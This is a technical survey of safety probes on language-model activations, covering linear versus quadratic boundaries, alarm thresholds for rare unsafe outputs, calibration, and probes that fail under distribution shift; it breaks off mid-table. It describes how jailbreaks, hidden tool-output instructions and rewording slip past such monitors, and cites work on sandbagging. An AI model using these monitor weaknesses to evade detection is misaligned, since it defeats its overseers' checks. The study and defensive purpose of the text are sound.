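*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm. Each probe used the outputs of attention blocks in Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful prompts and a baseline of ten Alpaca prompts. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the probes' 55 weight vectors.

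This does not establish that all kinds of harm shift activations in the same way, which would suit a linear discriminant. Every probe used Alpaca prompts as its baseline, so the weight vectors probably had a large part in common. They show how each kind of harm differs from Alpaca, but the covariance of the unsafe class depends on how the kinds differ from one another.

Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes. The new probes were still accurate, so harmful prompts also differed from Alpaca prompts in other directions. Both findings are tentative because there were so few prompts. The original probes were about 90% accurate on held-out examples but only 65% accurate on other datasets.

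Llorente-Saguer provides more direct evidence by comparing the leading principal components of harmful and benign activations, which are the directions in which each class varies most. In twelve models, the two classes' leading components were between 39 and 78 degrees apart, averaging 65 degrees. The angle would be zero if the covariances were equal and known exactly.

Some of that angle must be noise, because each component came from only 100 prompts. If activations had 2,048 coordinates, with 5% of the variance in the leading direction and the rest spread evenly, two samples of 100 from this one distribution would typically have leading components about 33 degrees apart. With only 1% of the variance in that direction, the angle would be about 62 degrees. Also, if two directions have almost the same variance, a tiny difference between the classes can change which one comes first, and the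 leading components are then 90 degrees apart even though the covariances hardly differ. The measured angles therefore suggest that the covariances are unequal but don't show by how much.

For a linear probe, a difference in covariance matters only if it affects the variance of the scores. Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference direction was on average 82 degrees from the leading benign component, so the scores included only about 2% of that component's variance. This may be why the mean difference worked well in all twelve models, even though the angle between the two classes' leading components varied a lot.

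### Box's M test

The standard test for equal covariances is Box's M, which the statistician George Box published in 1949. Friendly and Sigal (2018), in *Visualizing Tests for Equality of Covariance Matrices*, give a formula that for two classes becomes

M = (n₀ + n₁ − 2) ln|S| − (n₀ − 1) ln|S₀| − (n₁ − 1) ln|S₁|

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples in each class, S₀ and S₁ are the sample covariances, and S is the pooled covariance. M is zero if the sample covariances are identical, and positive otherwise. If both classes are Gaussian with the same true covariance, M approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d(d + 1)/2 degrees of freedom, after a small correction for sample size. (Friendly and Sigal write the test statistic with −2 ln(M), but M as they define it is already a logarithm.) In one dimension, with 100 examples per class and sample variances of 1 and 9, M is about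 101, which is well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

The test doesn't work directly on most activation data. If a class has fewer examples than coordinates, its sample covariance has a determinant of zero, and the logarithm of that determinant is infinite. Researchers first have to reduce the activations to a few dimensions.

Heavy tails are a more serious problem. They make sample covariances vary more than they would for Gaussian data, so M is often large even when the true covariances are equal. For example, the case closest to the measurements on Llama is a Student-t distribution with ν = 10. With ten coordinates that follow this distribution, by large-sample theory, a test that should wrongly reject equality 5% of the time would do so about half the time.

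M also gives directions with little variance as much influence as any others. In Fisher's iris data, the first two principal components account for nearly 98% of the variance, but Friendly and Sigal found clearer differences between the species' covariances in the last two. (*Iris setosa* also has less variable petals than the other species, so the method's original example violates the equal-covariance assumption. With a separation of about 10, this hardly affects the errors.)

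According to Friendly and Sigal, researchers often use a preliminary test like this to choose between LDA and QDA. That seems a poor way to choose a safety probe because, as with tests of normality, enough data will make M significant even if the difference is too small to matter. And a large difference does not guarantee that QDA, with two estimated covariances, will make fewer errors. Box similarly criticized preliminary tests on variances, likening them to sending out a rowing boat to see if the sea is calm enough for a liner. Comparing the two classifiers on held-out prompts is simpler and measures what the developer cares about.

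### Do curved probes detect more harm?

Zhu and Khalili derived their quadratic probe from Gaussian classes with unequal covariances, but to detect harmful prompts they trained it with the logistic loss instead of estimating the two covariances. They limited the quadratic term to a sum of a few products, each of two linear scores, and the number of products is the rank. The test set combined harmful prompts from three collections with harmless ones from Alpaca.

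| Probe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.9% | 0.997 |
| Quadratic, rank 1 | 88.9% | 0.992 |
| Quadratic, rank 2 | 91.7% | 0.980 |
| Quadratic, rank 4 | 94.7% | 0.996 |

Only the rank-4 quadratic probe was more accurate than the linear probe, and no quadratic probe had a higher AUROC. A quadratic probe with its quadratic term set to zero is a linear probe, so the lower scores at ranks 1 and 2 must come from overfitting or imperfect training.

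The linear probe's main fault here was probably its threshold. If the two classes were equally common and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.997 would allow an accuracy of about 97% at the best threshold. Moving the threshold might therefore have gained more than the rank-4 probe's 1.8 points.

The quadratic term was more useful for steering. Zhu and Khalili push each activation in the direction that raises the probe's score fastest, which for a quadratic probe varies from one activation to another. On questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the share of Llama 2 7B's answers judged true to 41.6%, compared with 38.1% for a linear probe. Applying the average of those directions to every activation gave 38.6%. The quadratic term evidently captured information about truthfulness, but these results don't show that it helps detect harm.

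Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Beyond Linear Probes*. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens and trained four types of probe on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts. The "quadratic only" probe has no linear term. The polynomial probe starts from a linear probe and adds terms up to the fifth degree. The table gives F1 scores on the test set.

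| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Quadratic only | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| Small neural network | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe on all four models, by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The quadratic probe gained up to 1.5 points on three models and lost 0.7 on the fourth. With only about 1,700 test prompts, differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

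Oldfield and colleagues held out a random part of the training data for validation. On Qwen3, the polynomial raised F1 from 95.8 to 97.6 in validation but only from 85.5 to 85.6 on the test set, so most of what the curved boundary learned there was apparently specific to the training collection. But on Gemma 3 and gpt-oss-20b, the polynomial gained more on the test set than in validation. Every probe scored about ten or more points lower on the test set than in validation, so the change of data affected F1 far more than the shape of the boundary did.

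A curved boundary may still help with particular kinds of harm. Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy improvements of up to 10% over a linear probe for some categories on some models. One would expect this if some kinds of harm lie away from the main direction, although the largest of many such differences is bound to be partly due to chance.

Neither study reports detection scores for QDA, which estimates a separate covariance for each class. Their results show that a curved boundary improves little on a linear probe trained with the logistic loss. A linear discriminant could gain more from a curved boundary, because its direction and threshold both depend on a covariance averaged across the classes.

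### The cost of a second covariance

For activations with d coordinates, QDA estimates about d²/2 more numbers than the linear discriminant, or another 8.4 million when d is 4,096. It also estimates each class's covariance from that class's examples alone. With 20,000 safe prompts and 2,000 unsafe ones, the pooled covariance has an inverse but the unsafe one does not. Scoring is also slower because the quadratic term takes more than 8 million multiplications per activation, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe.

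Even with perfect estimates, QDA would be fragile in so many dimensions, because small differences in variance add up. Suppose both classes have the same mean, and every coordinate has a variance of 1 for safe activations and 1.1 for unsafe ones. No linear rule can separate these classes, but with 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, QDA can do so with an error rate below 2% by measuring each activation's distance from the mean.

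Now suppose that half the activations in each class are 20% farther from the mean than this model predicts and the other half are 20% closer, as in the earlier example of varying lengths. The same rule then flags the distant half of each class, so it is no better than guessing. It would also put the odds that a distant safe activation is unsafe at about e⁷³ to 1. The linear discriminant avoids this problem because the squared length cancels out of its score.

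Regularized QDA limits the number of examples needed by pulling the two covariances towards each other and towards a simpler matrix. In some of their steering experiments, Zhu and Khalili replace each class's covariance with

(1 − λ)(Σ̂ₖ + Σ̂) + λvₖI

where Σ̂ₖ is the class's own estimate, Σ̂ is the pooled one, vₖ is the class's average variance per coordinate, and λ is between 0 and 1. Adding the pooled estimate makes the two classes more alike, and the last term is ordinary shrinkage. Zhu and Khalili say that λ = 1 recovers the mean difference, but this is exact only if both classes have the same average variance. Otherwise the boundary is a sphere, and the classifier has the same weakness with unusually long activations.

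Low-rank probes reduce the number of parameters much more. Zhu and Khalili's rank-4 probe has 36,865 parameters for 4,096 coordinates. Oldfield and colleagues write the quadratic term as a weighted sum of 64 squared linear scores, which takes about 262,000 parameters for the same number of coordinates. A low-rank quadratic term is a good approximation if the two covariances differ in only a few directions. For example, suppose the unsafe class consists of ten kinds of harm, each with the same covariance around its own mean as the whole safe class. Then Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹ has a rank of at most nine. Oldfield and colleagues expect their probes to need stronger regularization on small training sets, but they did not test them on such sets.

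A more detailed covariance can also make a probe transfer less well to new data. Kawasaki and Lee built a detector for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Their discriminant uses the share of each attention head's attention that falls on the user's instructions, rather than activations. For Qwen2 1.5B, they had only 51 examples from the AgentDojo benchmark and trained on part of them. With a full covariance, the detector's AUROC was 0.917 on held-out AgentDojo examples but averaged only 0.621 on three other datasets. With variances alone, it was 0.883 on AgentDojo and averaged 0.835 on the others. Both versions used one covariance matrix for the two classes, whereas QDA would have had to estimate two from the same few examples.

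## Where should the alarm threshold sit when unsafe outputs are rare?

A threshold halfway between the two classes' mean scores suits a test set that is half unsafe. If only one item in 10,000 is unsafe, almost every alarm at that threshold is false. A developer can raise the threshold with a formula that uses the base rate and how harmful missed detections and false alarms are, or can choose a false-positive rate in advance and set the threshold using the scores of texts known to be safe. The second method becomes unreliable when live traffic differs from those texts.

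### One unsafe item in 10,000

Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe items follow bell curves of equal width, with the unsafe mean four standard deviations above the safe mean (Δ = 4). Of every million items, 100 are unsafe. A threshold halfway between the means catches about 98 of those 100 but also flags about 22,700 safe items, so fewer than one alarm in 200 is correct.

The base-rate term in the Bayes-optimal threshold is ln 9,999, or 9.21, which raises the cut-off by 9.21/4 = 2.3 standard deviations, to 4.3 above the safe mean. At that threshold, the probe raises about eight false alarms per million items and 82% of its alarms are correct, but recall falls from 97.7% to 38%. If a missed attack counts the same as a false alarm, this threshold gives the fewest errors, 70 per million compared with 100 for never flagging anything.

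If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule flags x when c·π₁p₁(x) exceeds π₀p₀(x). The factor c subtracts ln c from the base-rate term, which lowers the cut-off by (ln c)/Δ standard deviations.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cut-off above the safe mean | Recall | False alarms per million items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | 38% | 8 | 82% |
| 10 | 3.73 | 61% | 97 | 39% |
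| 100 | 3.15 | 80% | 810 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.58 | 92% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 98% | 22,700 | 0.4% |

In the last row the cost ratio cancels the base rate, and the threshold is back at the halfway point.

Developers sometimes weight error rates instead of individual errors, which can be misleading. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted error on validation data, with a weight of 50 on the false-positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the share of attacks missed. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, safe prompts would so outnumber attacks that these weights would make one missed attack as bad as about 1,000 false alarms, even though they seem to strongly favor avoiding false alarms.

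### Why a high AUROC says little about this region

Under the Gaussian assumption, about eight in a million safe scores exceed a cut-off at 4.3 standard deviations. A set of 10,000 safe prompts would probably contain no scores that high, so the formula extrapolates from the middle of the distribution. If the scores instead had the mildly heavy tails of the earlier Student-t example (ν = 10), about 360 safe scores per million would exceed the cut-off, and fewer than a tenth of the alarms would be correct.

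AUROC barely changes when a small fraction of safe items start to score very high, because it gives every safe item equal weight. If 0.1% of safe items rise above every unsafe one, AUROC falls by at most 0.001. But any threshold low enough to catch even one unsafe item would then also flag about 1,000 safe items per million.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case for a logistic-regression probe on Mistral 7B, tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The probe's AUROC was 0.968 on a family of jailbreaks that add an optimized string of text to a harmful request, but its recall was 0% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 47% at 5%. If the scores had followed bell curves of equal width, recall would have been about 62% and 84%. All the prompts in this family share one underlying request, so their scores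 probably lie close together, and a small change in the threshold can switch the probe from missing most of them to catching most of them. Another detector in the paper, on Llama 2, caught 11% of the same family at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%.

When unsafe items are rare, the area under the precision-recall curve is more informative than AUROC. It is the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises from 0 to 1, and it depends on the base rate. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu built a detector that flags when a model answers a harmful request instead of refusing. The detector compares an activation's distances to its nearest neighbours among answered and refused training examples, so it isn't a linear probe. Its AUROC was 0.960, but the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.587.

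The test set had 14 answered requests and 226 refused ones. If the scores for each class followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC and class sizes would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.74, so the imbalance alone explains much of the drop. With only 14 positive examples, chance may explain the rest. Xu's accuracy and F1 score imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 and wrongly flagged 27 of the 226. At the same error rates, if one response in 10,000 were harmful, only about one alarm in 1,300 would be correct.

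Developers can also train a probe specifically for the false-positive rates they are willing to accept. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a probe that predicts refusals to rank examples well at false-positive rates up to 10%, ignoring higher rates. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But with thresholds calibrated for a 10% limit, it raised recall from 78% to 81% and cut the false-positive rate from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version aimed at rates up to 5% had lower recall than ordinary training (57% versus 72%), so the approach isn't dependable yet.

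### Fixing a false-positive budget

Few developers can say how many false alarms one missed attack is worth, and the base rate of attacks is usually a guess. The Neyman-Pearson approach requires neither number. It fixes the largest acceptable false-positive rate α and then maximizes recall. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, the linear discriminant still gives the best direction, and only the threshold changes.

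Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, compare two ways to set that cut-off for a linear discriminant. One relies on the Gaussian model, which gives

t = w·μ₀ + Δ·Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

when the means and covariance are known. The other uses only the ranking of safe scores from held-out examples. Tong and colleagues developed a version of the Gaussian method for rare diseases, where the class they want to protect may have only a few dozen examples. Safe text is plentiful, so a safety probe can usually use the ranking method.

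Setting the threshold at the score that a share α of the held-out safe texts exceed controls the false-positive rate only roughly. With 10,000 safe texts and a limit of 0.1%, using the tenth-highest score gives a true rate above 0.1% nearly half the time. To be 95% confident of staying within the limit, a developer has to use the fifth-highest score.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of examples. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of no alarms in n independent safe texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so zero alarms in 3,000 texts shows only that the rate is below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that confidence, the smallest usable calibration set has 59 safe texts for a false-positive budget of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Checking the eight-in-a-million rate from the first example would take about 355,000.

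Using the minimum number of safe texts lowers recall, because the threshold then has to be the highest safe score in the set. For Gaussian scores with Δ = 3 and a 5% false-positive budget, recall is typically about 77% with 59 safe texts, compared with 91% if the developer knew the exact cut-off.

These counts refer to independent examples. Gao had only 23 independent types of safe task with which to calibrate a monitor for a web-browsing agent. Even a 10% limit on false positives requires 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly does not count this as a false-positive rate of zero.

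*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a looser bound, which adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) to the target false-positive rate, where m is the number of safe examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this adds 1.4 percentage points, far too much for a budget of 0.1%. According to the paper, controlling false positives also places no limit on the share of unsafe items missed.

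Conformal methods keep the false-positive rate at or below a chosen level α, on average over possible calibration sets. The developer counts how many of the m safe calibration scores are at least as high as the new item's score, adds one, divides by m + 1, and flags the item if the result is at most α. For α = 0.1%, this requires only 999 safe texts, but the false-positive rate for a particular calibration set may exceed α.

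The guarantee requires the new safe item and the calibration items to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same traffic meet this condition. A new product, user group or language can violate it.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied conformal thresholds to language models that screen emails for threats such as phishing. For Claude Sonnet 4, the false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%.

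### When the traffic changes

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set a probe's threshold to block 1% of a general collection of instructions. At the same threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. If the scores in both collections were normally distributed with equal spread, a shift of 1.7 standard deviations could cause this increase. The benchmark's harmless prompts are counterparts of its harmful ones, so some increase was to be expected. Another of their probes, on an earlier layer, separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.87, but its AUROC for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones was only 0.64. Its scores evidently depended more on where a prompt came from than on whether it was harmful.

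Ordinary user traffic can cause the same problem. Tehabsim and colleagues set their logistic-regression probe's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. Depending on the language model, the probe then flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 15% to 26% from WildChat. The probe's safe training examples also included Dolly prompts, so it may have learned to score prompts in that style low.

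Recalibrating the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% or less, but average recall over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Much of the original recall had depended on exceeding the allowed false-positive rate.

A threshold that raises no false alarms during calibration can still raise many when the tasks change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests an agent guardrail that compares texts for similarity. The guardrail isn't a probe, but it also needs a threshold. It raised no alarms on 192 calibration items, which would support a false-alarm rate below about 1.6% if new items came from the same source. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies to legitimate tasks and 35.9% of another's.

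Sometimes moving the threshold can't correct a probe's errors. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes five probes with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on their original task. They were then tested on 70 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless twin. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the harmless twins. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left an error of 23% to 33%, because the probes ranked the requests less accurately, with AUROC between 0.70 and 0.86.

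Thresholds transfer better between collections of real conversations. Tehabsim and colleagues found smaller errors when moving thresholds between ToxicChat and WildChat than when starting from Dolly. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier systems, which used separate classifiers instead of probes, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, one by a factor of nearly three, which meant fewer false alarms than intended.

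Rarity makes this kind of drift easy to notice. If one item in 10,000 is unsafe, unsafe items can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the share of traffic flagged, so that share is almost the false-positive rate. A developer who aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and sees 0.5% of traffic flagged knows that something has changed, without labelling any conversations. Checking a sample of the alarms would show whether the cause is an attack campaign. For the same reason, developers can calibrate the threshold on unlabelled traffic for a false-positive budget of 1%, but not for one of 0.001%, because unsafe items would then make up most of the highest scores.

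### Many chances for a false alarm

A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm at any of them. If each of n tokens has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao gives the example of a 5% rate repeated ten times, which results in a 40% probability of at least one false alarm. If the false alarms are not independent, this probability can be anywhere from p to np (or 100%, if np is larger).

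If token scores were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate for a 500-token reply at 0.1% would require a rate of two in a million per token. With Gaussian scores, the cut-off would rise from 3.1 to 4.6 standard deviations above the safe mean. Scores of neighbouring tokens tend to be correlated, so the right cut-off is probably lower, but calculating it requires knowing how strong the correlation is.

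Kramár and colleagues' results show how badly a threshold for short prompts can fail on long ones. Their linear probe with a moving average flagged 1.0% of harmless short coding prompts, but 13.6% of similar prompts lengthened with added code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The rate rose from 1.1% to 82% for a non-linear probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens. Averaging a linear probe's scores over the whole prompt kept the rate at 0.5%, but that probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

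A developer can calibrate the threshold on each conversation's highest score, since that score determines whether the alarm goes off. This means running the probe over complete safe conversations, with the same smoothing as the live system, and setting the threshold from the highest scores. Each conversation counts as one example, however many tokens it has. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also calibrates a threshold for signals that arrive step by step, and can control the risk either on average or with high probability.

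This can make a probe with a good AUROC useless. Gao tested whether a monitor could predict that an agent would obey instructions hidden in a tool's output. Each task had ten attempts, and Gao set thresholds using the highest safe score per task. One monitor ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 5% of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. For the main activation monitor, a threshold meant to give false alarms on 10% of tasks gave them on 18.7%. If the calibration and test tasks came from the same distribution, a rate this high would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tests.

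### Recalibrating the scores

A probe is well calibrated if 10% of the items to which it assigns a 10% probability of being unsafe are unsafe. If a probe trained on balanced data gives an item a 99% probability of being unsafe, the odds are 99 to 1. When only one in 10,000 outputs is unsafe, the developer has to divide those odds by 9,999, which lowers the probability to about 1%.

Correcting other errors in the probabilities requires labelled data. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, while isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve of any shape. Isotonic regression can create ties, but neither method otherwise changes the order of the scores, so a developer with a fixed false-positive budget gets nearly the same alarms with or without them. Bista and colleagues found no practical difference between these methods and a raw threshold in tests on commercial language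 models' scores, which took only 10 or 11 distinct values.

Calibrated probabilities matter when a developer weighs the consequences of errors, combines several detectors or shows a probability to a reviewer. An accurate classifier may still give poorly calibrated probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate safety classifiers tested, but their probabilities were less reliable. It also counts wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence, which an average calibration error can hide. The average is especially uninformative when harm is rare. A classifier that gives every item a 0.01% probability of being harmful is perfectly calibrated if one item in 10,000 is harmful, but it can't distinguish harmful items from harmless ones.

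### The probe as a first filter

Suppose the Δ = 4 probe is the first stage of a cascade like Anthropic's and passes on 5.5% of safe items. Its threshold is 1.6 standard deviations above the safe mean, where safe items are still plentiful, and it passes on 99% of unsafe items. If a second classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the probe's within each class, the combined system catches 94% of unsafe items and flags 0.055% of safe ones. At the same false-positive rate, the probe alone would catch 77% of unsafe items.

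Most of this benefit depends on the independence assumption. If the probe also flags every safe item that the second classifier flags, the combined false-positive rate stays at 1%. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. This is encouraging, but it concerns attacks, so it doesn't show whether both stages wrongly flag the same harmless conversations.

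The second classifier also needs its own threshold, set for the traffic it receives. In this example, about one in 550 of the items passed on is unsafe, compared with one in 10,000 originally, and the safe ones are those that most resemble harmful text. A threshold set on general traffic would probably produce too many false alarms.

The first threshold should depend mainly on recall, because the second stage can't catch an item that the probe has let through. In an earlier cascade without probes, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of their internal attack examples, and about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. Setting a threshold this way requires enough unsafe examples to measure recall. Xu's detector caught 13 of 14, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 66% to almost 100%.

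McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the conversations with scores closest to the median to a larger model, because their probe's probabilities were not calibrated well enough to treat 50% as the point of greatest uncertainty. This worked on their test sets because half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay between the two classes. If only one conversation in 10,000 were unsafe, the median would fall in the middle of the safe scores, and the rule would send typical safe conversations to the larger model.

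## What can go wrong even when the statistical assumptions hold?

Even if the activations are Gaussian with equal covariances, the linear discriminant is guaranteed to be optimal on new text only if that text comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Otherwise, a discriminant that was optimal for the training distribution can misclassify most prompts of some kinds.

Suppose one coordinate of an activation measures harm and another measures how terse a prompt is. Within each class, the two are independent and have variance 1. All the unsafe training prompts are terse and all the safe ones are chatty, and the class means differ by 2 in the harm coordinate and by 4 in the terseness coordinate. The discriminant therefore gives terseness twice as much weight as harm. But real users write safe and unsafe prompts in both styles, so the probe can misclassify terse safe prompts and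 chatty unsafe ones.

| Error | Discriminant | Probe on the harm coordinate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a chatty safe prompt | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Misses a terse unsafe prompt | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Flags a terse safe prompt | 91% | 15.9% |
| Misses a chatty unsafe prompt | 91% | 15.9% |

A chatty unsafe prompt outscores a terse safe one only 3% of the time, so no threshold would help with those two groups. Held-out prompts from the original collections wouldn't reveal the problem, because on them the discriminant looks far better than the probe that works equally well on all four groups.

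### Harmful meaning or familiar wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained support vector machines on the last token's activation in seven models. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. They then trained probes on harmless Alpaca instructions and one harmful dataset, and tested them on other datasets. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is recall at the probe's original threshold.

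| Llama 3.1 model | Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

These losses are far larger than the one or two points of F1 that curved boundaries gained in the last comparisons. A new threshold might recover some of the lost recall, but it is hard to say how much because Wang and colleagues report accuracy, not AUROC.

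The original datasets were evidently easy to tell apart. In the 8B model, a probe on the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text, was already 97.9% accurate on familiar data. A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy. The probes could therefore have relied on wording, though these results don't prove that they did.

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged only 4% of the prompts derived from AdvBench, down from 79%. The sentence pattern clearly mattered, but the researchers don't report what happens when harmful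 prompts are rephrased in the same way, so a probe that labels anything unfamiliar as safe would also have done well. Some of the replacements were also odd, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for words that resemble the originals in sound or form.

Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better in Gemma 3 4B, classifying 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites correctly. A more flexible boundary helps little if harm and style always occur together in the training data.

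Alarming vocabulary also caused errors. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about killing a Python process. By contrast, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator had an F1 of 97.4 on XSTest with an 8B Llama model, so it flagged at most about 4% of the safe prompts. Its training set was much larger and more varied, so the failure probably isn't inherent to probes.

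*The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. That is far below chance, so these probes must have ranked most pairs backwards, as the discriminant does with chatty unsafe and terse safe prompts. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports losses of 8 to 38 points for probes that detect bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), after deleting text that included system prompts and the model's written reasoning. Such text can be good evidence, but a probe that depends on it adds little to a classifier that reads the conversation.

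### Leaving out a whole dataset

Ordinary cross-validation can hide the fact that a classifier has learned to recognise datasets instead of malicious prompts, because every dataset contributes to both the training and the test examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) instead holds out each dataset in turn and trains on the others. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merges. Eleven of the resulting 17 are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to label its prompts correctly.

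| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The right-hand column pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If their scores lie on slightly different scales, pooling lowers the AUROC even when each classifier ranks its own prompts well. But accuracy on single datasets also fell when Fomin left them out of training, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed dataset, though only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Results on one model also don't reliably predict results on another, even for the same dataset. The probe caught 98.9% of attacks hidden in tool outputs on Llama 3.1 8B and none of them on Qwen3.5 2B.

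A linear classifier could identify the source dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. One remedy, deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, raised the probe's accuracy by 21 points on one collection of malicious emails but lowered it by 34 points on the tool attacks. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Some of those directions evidently also carried information about harm. Six other standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets, changed overall accuracy by at most one point.

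Fomin also tested a Gaussian classifier that works like a single layer of the Moderator, so it is a linear discriminant if the classes share a covariance. It averaged 76.0% accuracy on held-out datasets, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. Fomin suggests that detecting hidden instructions requires a learned boundary.

This comparison is less favourable to logistic regression than it looks, because the two classifiers had different false-positive rates. On the purely benign datasets, the Gaussian classifier flagged 3.1% of prompts and logistic regression flagged 6.8%. Fomin also reports logistic regression's recall at a false-positive rate of 3.0%, which allows a fairer comparison. The Gaussian figures below are estimates based on that classifier's accuracy on each dataset.

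| Type of attack | Logistic regression | Gaussian classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 64% | 70% |
| Jailbreaks | 56% | about 65% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 54% | 84% |
| Instructions hidden in tool outputs | 88% | 100% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 60% | about 33% |

The Gaussian classifier is more accurate on four of the five types. Its overall accuracy is lower only because of the remaining type, which makes up almost a quarter of the benchmark.

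The direction a probe needs to detect malicious text can depend on where the text appears, even when the wording is identical. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) put the same instructions either in a user's message or in the description of a tool that an AI agent can call. Linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B did well within each setting, but near the end of the network, probes trained on one setting were only 50% to 55% accurate on the other. They conclude that the model encodes the signal non-linearly. The signal could instead be linear in both settings but point in different directions, which is a simpler explanation and fits the good results within each setting.

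### Detecting a behaviour and causing it

A direction that detects a behaviour perfectly may have no part in producing it. One test is to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour persists. For a direction v of length 1, this means replacing each activation x with x − (x·v)v.

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this test to refusal and sycophancy. The post is by one author and covers four model families, with details for three of them.

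| Behaviour and model | Effect of removing the mean difference | Effect of removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama 3 | less refusal | less refusal |
| Refusal, Gemma 2 | 3 points more refusal | less refusal |
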